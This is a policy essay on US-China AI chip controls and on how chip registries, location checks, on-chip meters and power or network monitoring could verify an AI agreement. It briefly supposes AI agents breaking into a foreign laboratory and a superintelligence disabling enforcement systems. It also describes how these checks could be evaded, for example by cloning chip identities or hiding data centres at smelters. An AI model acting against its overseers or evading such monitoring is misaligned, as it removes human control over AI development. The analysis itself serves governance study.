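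The absence of known sabotage is weak evidence against hidden sabotage, because neither the attacker nor the victim would have much reason to announce it. It is better evidence against the most escalatory attacks, such as a missile strike on an American data centre, which nobody could conceal. China has carried out no such attack in four years of chip controls. But it has had other options throughout, including rented chips, distillation and mineral controls, and the November rule and better defences against distillation are now closing some of them.

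## What separate chip supply chains do to AI agreements

An agreement to limit AI could give the United States and China less reason to sabotage each other's AI projects, but only if each could check that the other was complying. These checks would depend mainly on chips, because inspectors can count them. Checking is easiest while a few companies make every advanced chip, but chip controls push China to build a separate supply chain. The controls could therefore make an agreement harder to enforce before the two countries have negotiated one.

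### Why a shared supply chain makes limits enforceable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or methods. Outsiders can detect large training runs because these need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can keep chips from particular buyers, engineers can measure how much computing a chip does, and only a few firms control the key stages of production.

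The small number of firms in the chip supply chain matters most for an agreement. TSMC's records show roughly how many leading AI processors exist. Inspectors could compare that total with the number of chips that owners declare and ask where any undeclared chips went. If a country broke the agreement, suppliers could stop deliveries to it.

The same firms could also build safeguards into every chip at the factory. Sastry and colleagues discuss one such safeguard, a physical limit on how fast chips exchange data. Chips with slow links could still run a model for users, but thousands of them could not easily train a large one together. Another safeguard would block a risky training run unless several parties approved it.

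Such features can take up little of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100.

Time is the bigger problem. Ansari reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed. By one estimate he cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If work had started in 2026, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. A treaty could rely on them only if China still used chips from the shared supply chain then.

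### What China's own chips would change

Once China can make enough good chips, foreign suppliers can no longer punish it by cutting off deliveries. Nor can anyone work out how many chips China has from those suppliers' sales records, and any features the suppliers build into their chips cover only the ones China still buys. Strict monitoring of American chips could speed up this separation of supply chains, known as decoupling, by giving buyers a reason to prefer Huawei's. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute.

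The supply chains have only begun to separate, since Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's. But few new American chips are reaching China legally, now that Nvidia has stopped sending H200s there. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own range of chips. He thinks they are probably many years behind.

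### Registries and missing chips

A chip registry would list every advanced chip with its owner and location. When all the chips come from one supply chain, the registry can start from the factory's production records. If China had a separate supply chain, the registry would still work for chips from TSMC, but Washington would have to trust Chinese factories to report everything they made. A factory could leave out a whole batch, and no foreign company would have a record of it. China would likewise have to trust American and Taiwanese records.

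Even chips from a single American company are hard to trace after they are sold. C4ADS, a nonprofit research group, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips along trade routes in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* reports that The Wall Street Journal alleged Megaspeed helped move about $12 billion of chips to China in 15 months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

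Suppose inspectors used these figures to estimate how many Nvidia chips China had left out of its declaration. The table uses an assumed cost of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, and divides each total into groups of 20,000 chips, enough for one large training run.

| Evidence | Value | Chips | Groups of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments that C4ADS traced | $13.4 million | 335 | 0.02 |
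| Purchases linked to Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | 115,000 | 6 |
| Transfers that the Journal alleged | $12 billion | 300,000 | 15 |

These figures measure different things. The lowest covers only the chips investigators could trace, the middle one may include chips that never left Southeast Asia, and the highest is an unproven allegation. But inspectors would have to work with evidence like this, which is consistent with anything from a few hundred missing chips to enough for 15 large training runs at once.

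Chinese-made chips would be harder still to count. Suppose outsiders know that a Chinese factory processes exactly 4,000 silicon wafers a month and that each has room for 60 chips. That makes 2.88 million chips a year, including faulty ones. If outsiders know only that between 30% and 40% of the chips work, the factory could be producing from 864,000 to 1,152,000 usable chips a year. The difference of 288,000 is nearly as large as the number in the Journal's allegation, and it would grow to 864,000 after three years of steady production. The real uncertainty may be greater, because outsiders rarely know the number of wafers either. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock of domestic chips in April 2026 had a range of 540,000 H100-equivalents.

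### Location checks and on-chip reporting

Nvidia's location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, can be at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

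The check also has to identify the chip that responded. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), Nvidia puts a digital certificate in each data-centre processor during manufacture, and the chip uses it to sign its reports. An auditor can then match the chip to an export licence. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* explains that the checks rely on Nvidia's own master certificates and verification service, so anyone using them has to trust Nvidia.

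With two supply chains, each side could check the location of its own chips, but the other would have little reason to believe the results. If a Chinese agency issued the certificates for Huawei's chips, it could copy a chip's identity into a second device, leave that device at the declared site and run the chip elsewhere. Beijing, in turn, would have to trust that American chips in China reported only their location.

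On-chip reporting would go further by recording how much computing a chip had done, which could reveal a forbidden training run. The H100 already has counters for finding faults that could do this, but an owner could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. A stronger design would put a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototype of any on-chip mechanism.

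On-chip reporting would work with two supply chains only if Chinese and American chips both had a meter that both governments trusted. Publishing the meter's design would let each side's engineers examine it but would not prove that a factory had followed it, so inspectors would need to pick finished chips at random and take them apart. Ansari argues that the meters would not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering left traces, which is roughly the principle behind the seals that international nuclear inspectors use.

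### Inspections, power and networks

Inspectors who count the chips in a data centre don't rely on data reported by the chips, so inspections would work just as well with two supply chains. The host would have to trust that the inspectors' instruments don't collect secrets, but both sides could examine the instruments beforehand. However, inspectors can count only the chips they are allowed to see, and a list of data centres would help anyone planning sabotage.

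Power use can reveal sites that a government has not declared. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Ansari, or an average of 150 kilowatts. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H200 chips would draw 14 megawatts before cooling, more than 90 times as much. Satellites with infrared cameras can detect the heat from a large data centre no matter who made its chips, so neither side has to trust the other's hardware.

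But electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms. A government could also hide a data centre at one of the aluminium smelters that Harithas, the CSIS analyst, suggested. A big smelter uses several hundred megawatts, so the data centre's 14 megawatts would add only a few percent.

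Network traffic provides more detail, because chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data in regular patterns. Software that combined network, power and processor measurements identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model. The measurements came from operators who were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against developers who disguise their work. It becomes less accurate when developers spread training across several cloud providers. The method would also work on Chinese chips, but only if China let inspectors attach meters to the cables or the United States trusted China's own readings.

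### From fleet management to export audits

China's reaction to location tracking suggests that it would be hard to put monitoring features into chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on AI chips under export restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone else to get into a device. According to CGTN (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location checks and said that American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies.

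Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Thubron, in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*. The regulator published no proof of a backdoor. Beijing may also have had a commercial motive, since public doubts about the H20's security would help Huawei, and Washington had allowed sales of the chip to resume only that month.

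By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could show which country its chips were in. Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described it as an optional update. Nvidia made the product, called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026 and presented it as a way to find overheating, faulty or idle chips (NVIDIA, 2026). Cloud companies in Southeast Asia then had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software would let neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

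Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves and can read the code of the part that runs on their servers. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a chip off. It is therefore not a backdoor in the usual sense. But within a year, this voluntary management tool had become a compulsory aid to American export enforcement. A Chinese official who suspected in 2025 that location tracking would serve Washington was largely right, even if the accusation about hidden access was unfounded.

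The tool, Fleet Intelligence, had also done little to stop smuggling by then. Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, although Jensen Huang had said that Nvidia "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed. The hardware's manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first gone to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips. Even if all were of the latest generation, they would represent only about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how audits will establish location. The tool's cryptographic identity checks work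 only on Blackwell and newer chips, not on the H200.

A treaty could use much the same technology and send the reports to a body that both countries helped run. Washington has made such a treaty harder to propose by first using the technology to keep chips from China. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether information they gave inspectors would reach American export officials.

### Whether independence would make inspection easier to accept

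China might be more willing to let inspectors in if it no longer needed American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that about half of China's computing power comes from smuggled or rented chips. If China declared all of these honestly, Washington would learn which routes to close. An honest declaration would do China much less harm once its own factories could replace those chips. Beijing would also be negotiating as an equal, without fearing that Washington might demand a new concession before every shipment.

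The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for the idea that a state is more likely to accept inspections once it has caught up with its rival. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, proposed international control of atomic energy with inspections, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. The two countries were roughly equal by the early 1970s, but their treaties of that decade relied on satellites to check compliance. The Soviet Union did not sign a treaty letting American inspectors visit its missile sites until 1987. Equality may have been necessary for inspections, but it was not enough until Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

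China would also need more inspection if it made its own chips. Inspectors can check imported chips against the seller's records, but to count domestic ones they would need access to Chinese factories, where they might learn industrial secrets. A self-sufficient China would have less to gain from an agreement unless it feared AI itself or wanted limits on American projects. Those motives might make its leaders more willing to allow inspections, but the count would be less reliable than when China imported its chips.

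Inspectors could avoid some of this problem by counting China's chips before domestic production grows much larger. They would then have a reliable starting figure and would mainly need to track new output. But China still depends on smuggled and rented chips, so an honest count would also hurt it most now.

### What the two governments have agreed

None of the AI agreements the United States and China have reached so far requires anyone to count chips. When Xi met Trump in Busan in October 2025, he listed AI as one area where the two countries could work together. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) found it unclear how the White House had responded. Their Beijing summit in May 2026 produced no signed document on a proposed framework for governing AI, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026).

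The two governments achieved more at their Washington summit in September, where they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

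The announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. These details matter. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, for example, the channel could calm Chinese officials only if the company quickly told the US government.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Chinese state media reported a broader statement that did not mention military operations. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

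Bessent's version leaves open what counts as a "major" operation and what the person has to do. An officer who spends an hour studying a target is involved, but so is one who approves a computer's list of 200 in a minute. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A chip registry could not verify either commitment, because counting chips does not show who approved an attack.

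Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he had told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit the day before that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might consider a deal with one country compatible with rejecting global rules, but the two statements give little idea of what he would accept.

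### Whether the controls affected the talks

The new chip controls did not block the November talks. The presidents met as planned three days after Washington issued its rule on rented computing power, and China's account of the meeting still included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But Beijing does sometimes break off security talks over a grievance, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

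There is also little sign that the controls prompted the talks. If they had, Beijing would probably have asked for chips in return for AI safeguards, or Washington would have offered them. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and they do not appear in China's account of the meeting, though the presidents may have discussed them in private. Other pressures may better explain the timing, since Trump announced the guardrails while facing criticism over a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

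The talks may have influenced the controls, since Trump reportedly delayed tougher chip limits before he travelled. "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there," he told reporters. American officials otherwise treat the talks and the controls as compatible. Bessent promoted the incident channel in the preparatory meetings and has also pressed the Commerce Department to restrict some Nvidia exports faster. After Shenzhen, he said that competition would not affect the military understanding and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

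Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips has probably made talks on AI safety less likely. She told CNA that Chinese officials see a fight within the American government and don't know whom they can talk to. She blames this division more than the loss of chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, may be a stronger test of how Beijing reacts to restrictions. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat it as "a pretty big red line".

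The controls have hardly affected these talks so far, probably because neither government has had to do much. An incident channel needs only officials who will answer, and both sides can promise human involvement without opening their data centres. Under a limit on training, however, Washington would need to know how many chips China had smuggled or made, and Beijing would have to give that information to the government trying to restrict its supply.

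## Ways to restrict chips with less risk of provocation

No agreement on counting chips is in sight, so Washington will keep deciding on its own which chips China may have. Some ways of restricting them would alarm Beijing much more than others. The risk of a desperate response depends on how far China falls behind, whether its leaders expect the exclusion to last, how hard they push for self-reliance, and what Washington has left to offer or threaten later.

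### The main designs

Some China hawks want to deny China every advanced chip and deprive its laboratories of computing power, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In November Trump said he could accept selling no chips, though he would rather sell "older chips", WGCU reported. A complete ban opens the widest gap between the two countries at first, but Washington could then no longer threaten a ban and could bargain only by offering to lift it.

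The H200 licences work differently. The United States keeps the newest chips for itself and its allies and sells China an older generation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours such sales. The gap between American and Chinese chips stays steady only if the United States raises the limit on what it sells with each new generation, as with the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

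Washington could also let Chinese companies rent chips that they may not buy. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how this worked until the November rule, and the Carnegie Endowment has argued for leaving the rental market alone. Nobody can recall a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre, but a provider can quickly cut off access to a rented one. This gives Washington a lot of leverage, so Chinese companies that rent have good reason to worry. Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

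Matt Pottinger's 2023 proposal would restrict chipmaking tools but allow exports of most finished chips. China's leaders might conclude that Washington meant to keep China dependent forever, and they would then work even harder to develop Chinese chipmaking tools.

Before October 2022, the United States mostly tried to keep chips from particular military users. In 2015, for example, it restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions. This approach now has little support in Washington because inspectors can't easily stop a civilian company from training a model for the military. But it would be the least likely to convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold back their whole country.

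A sixth design would offer chips in exchange for commitments on AI safety. The entries in the table are judgements, because no government has tried most of these designs for long.

| Design | Size of the gap | Fear of permanent exclusion | Drive for self-reliance | Leverage left for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny all advanced chips | Widest at first, narrower if Chinese factories catch up | Highest | Strongest | An offer to lift the ban |
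| Sell older generations | Moderate, and steady if the limit rises | Lower, if buyers expect sales to last | Somewhat weaker | Future deliveries, but not chips already sold |
| Rent instead of selling | Moderate, depending on how much Washington allows | High, because access can end overnight | Strong | Large and immediate |
| Restrict only chipmaking tools | Small now, and slow to close | Moderate | Strong for tools, weaker for chips | Large until China can make its own tools |
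| Restrict only military users | Smallest | Lowest | Weakest, though it would not disappear | The unused threat of a wider ban |
| Offer access for safety commitments | Small if China joins, wide if it does not | Low if China can realistically qualify | Weaker for members | Large while China still wants the chips |

Most of these designs involve a tradeoff between leverage and reassurance, because buyers can rely less on chips that Washington can easily take away. Selling chips in small batches on a published schedule would be a compromise, because China would keep the chips it had received but could still lose future deliveries.

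### The dispute over the H200

Supporters of selling the H200 to China say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia and take customers away from Huawei. Officials came to think that selling the H200 while holding back the newer Blackwell chips could slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Trump argued in November that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

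Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on the sales: independent testing in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on exports to China at half of what American customers receive.

Opponents answer that the H200 is good enough to train modern models and that Chinese laboratories lack computing power more than anything else. On the estimates used earlier for a Taiwan cut-off, the United States will end 2026 with 8.6 times as much computing power as China, excluding rented chips. That ratio would have been about 6.9 if all 879,000 approved chips had arrived, and about 4.3 if Washington had approved all 3.4 million that companies asked to ship.

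Most of the H200s never reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government would not approve large imports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the U.S. official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that some 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting approval from China. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

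The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the chip family that includes the H200 in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, so if the Hong Kong figure is right, most of the chips there must be unsold.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's explanation that Chinese companies ordered few H200s fits this evidence badly. The companies clearly want the chips. CNA reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier.

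This weakens the dependence argument, because sales can't make China more dependent than Beijing allows. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running finished models. Huawei would therefore keep the part of the market where it can already compete. But the argument still has some force, because many customers choose Nvidia when they can. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards, for over $35 billion.

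Few H200s have been delivered, so the sales have also provided little computing power so far. But the chips that did arrive are going to training, the use that worries opponents most. A company with 10,000 H200s could complete a training run the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model's in about three and a half months, compared with nearly four years on the roughly 760 it is allowed to rent without a licence.

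Beijing may have had other reasons for being reluctant to let the H200 in. Leading Chinese laboratories had found Blackwell chips they could use outside China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, so they could do without the H200. The November rule should make it harder for them to use Blackwell chips abroad. If Beijing now lets the Hong Kong chips in, access to better ones abroad was probably an important reason for its reluctance. If it still refuses, protecting Huawei and distrust of American supplies are more likely explanations. Nvidia gave Beijing a new reason for distrust in November when it halted H200 shipments without saying why.

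### Chips in return for safety commitments

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests modeling the rules for chip exports on those for nuclear trade. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), he proposes an International AI Agency to set safety rules for the largest training runs and monitor compliance. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries the agency found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by complying.

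Belfield would start with a registry of chips, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and only at the end make access to chips depend on following the safety rules. The restrictions would cover few products, since the best AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. American laboratories would also have to follow the rules, which is a large change from the present controls.

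China would know in advance what it had to do to get the best chips. But Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of hostility between America and China, Chinese anger at the controls and American fear of espionage. If that agency refused to certify non-members, China could never qualify, and the agreement would look like a larger alliance to contain it. Belfield accepts that the agreement could increase tension with China, and that big buyers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a group of countries deciding who gets chips.

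The later H200 affair raises a doubt about Belfield's 2024 proposal. If Beijing turns down chips that come with fairly light conditions, it is unlikely to open its laboratories to inspectors to get them. A more attractive offer would include newer chips and some guarantee of supply. The penalty for cheating would also take effect slowly. Belfield points out that a country can't reach the frontier by stockpiling chips, because they soon fall behind newer ones. But a cheater could keep using the chips it had for years.

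Chatham House doubts that chips are worth much in negotiations. Smugglers can get round the controls, and developers are learning to do more with less computing power. Washington has also changed its policy so often that even its allies struggle to plan around it, and a rival has even less reason to count on a promised delivery. Chatham House would add other controls, including thresholds on the compute used for training, checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud, and limits on what those users may ask the models. Evading all of these at once would be harder, but they would also affect many more civilian users, so applying them only to America's adversaries would confirm Beijing's suspicion that China as a whole is the target.

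### Limits, reassurance and crisis channels

Washington can accompany any restriction with a statement of what it will not restrict. The November rule does this in a small way by exempting recommender systems. A fuller statement could specify which chips Chinese hospitals and carmakers will be able to buy, how the limit will rise, and how a company that breaks the rules can regain access, as ZTE did in 2018. Beijing would discount such a statement because Congress or the next president could overturn it, but would at least have a stated commitment to hold Washington to.

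The United States would find it harder to reassure rivals about how it would use a lead in AI. Mazarr suggests that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that Washington restrain its use of new AI capabilities so that it doesn't seem bent on subjugating others. He concedes that the governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

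His RAND colleague Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that foreign governments notice whatever fits their existing suspicions and believe actions over words when the two conflict. He adds that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on continued good behaviour. By that standard, chips that arrive every quarter would reassure Beijing more than a speech about peaceful intentions. Mueller also advises a leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. In a RAND model of AI races, a government's choice to speed up depends on how much it expects to gain from being first and how much risk it sees, which suggests why overselling matters. However, Washington can't control what AI companies say about AGI to impress investors.

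The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could keep an accident or a false alarm from leading to an attack, but it would not reduce either side's fear of falling behind. The channel would work better if each side could trace cyberattacks reliably, because officials could then support a denial with evidence. Mueller thinks the ability to trace attacks has no strategic drawback.

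### Promises made before the race is decided

Some bargains are possible only while the outcome is unknown. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to home insurance, which nobody will sell after lightning has struck the house. While either country might still lose, both should prefer a guaranteed share of future power to gambling for all of it.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of controlling 100 units of future resources and China has a 20% chance. Suppose also that the value of a holding is the square root of its size, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The gamble is then worth 8 to the United States (80% of 10), the same as 64 guaranteed units, and 2 to China (20% of 10), the same as 4 guaranteed units. Both would therefore prefer a guaranteed split of 80 and 20. But if they agreed to that split and the United States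 then won, it would have to give up 20 units to keep its promise, and China would have no way to collect them.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the two countries install automated systems to monitor and enforce the split. The countries would have to build these systems before either side won and trust that the winner's superintelligence could not disable them, but nobody yet knows how to assure them of that.

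*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) relies instead on the weaker side's leverage in a technology-sharing pact. If the leader stops sharing, the follower can start racing again, so the pact can hold where a simple promise of payment would fail. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too big nor too small. If the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage, the threat would no longer work, because the follower would be too far behind to compete.

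James Fearon doubts that such an advantage is possible against a nuclear power. He argues in the same collection as Mueller that even very advanced AI could not guarantee a successful first strike or a perfect defence, so nobody could safely invade China or the United States. If he is right, China could still punish a broken promise after losing the race, so the winner would have some reason to keep a promise made beforehand. If he is wrong, China could rely only on what it had received before losing, and perhaps not even on that, since the winner could demand it back.

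### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's April 2026 strategy, AGI Rideout, avoids relying on promises. It adapts an idea from nuclear strategy, in which a country rides out an attack if enough of its forces survive to retaliate. The United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow anyone down.

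Mueller's earlier chapter describes measures of this kind, such as spare capacity, dispersed sites and supply chains that no single failure can stop. Few of them threaten anyone, but companies have to spend money and give up efficiency in advance, and may refuse unless they see the need. Another RAND researcher, Jackson (2026), sees a competitive benefit too in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, since a resilient country that lost the first stage of the AI competition could still do better later.

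If the United States could tolerate a Chinese lead in AI, it would have less reason to hold China back and could use narrower chip controls. But American resilience alone would not reassure Chinese leaders. In the worked example of a declining state, a very destructive war became attractive only when submitting to the winner was ruinous, and only China's own resilience would make submission less ruinous. Washington therefore has an interest in Chinese banks, power grids and nuclear command systems being able to withstand AI attacks, though Congress would be hard to persuade to help protect them.

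Well-protected American data centres could even make China more nervous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain a leading state, and better protection would weaken that threat. Mueller observes that a country can't both protect itself as much as possible and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

### The hawkish reply

Hawks object that concessions reward threats. China won concessions in 2025 by restricting mineral exports, and a government that has seen threats work will probably make more of them.

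Washington can discourage threats by offering Beijing relief for good behaviour before Beijing makes any. Suppose Beijing values relief from a restriction at 5 and loses 1 by making a threat. If threats are the only way to get relief, a threat is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 20% chance of working. Now suppose Beijing could gain 3 by meeting published conditions, but would forfeit this by making a threat. A threat would then need more than an 80% chance of working to be worthwhile. This protects Washington only if it withdraws the offer after a threat, which it has often been reluctant to do.

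The other objection is that a narrower gap has its own dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that China is still in the race. On that view, every chip sold to China raises the chance that an authoritarian state wins. A close rival also tempts the leader to cut safety precautions, as in the 2013 race model, and could give Washington a motive to attack first.

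China could be dangerous even if it came second. Adler (2025), in *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition*, worries about a Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command. Even a small chance of success would be alarming, however good the American systems were. Adler concludes that being first is not enough, because the United States would have to be sure that China had stopped trying, and that getting it to stop might take a dominant lead.

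Adler thinks a dominant lead is far from assured. He wants the United States and China to limit the most dangerous systems and develop ways to check that the other has done so, rather than simply race harder. Trying for dominance through chip controls is also risky because, before the United States achieved it, the American lead would be large enough to frighten Beijing but too small to stop it from acting.
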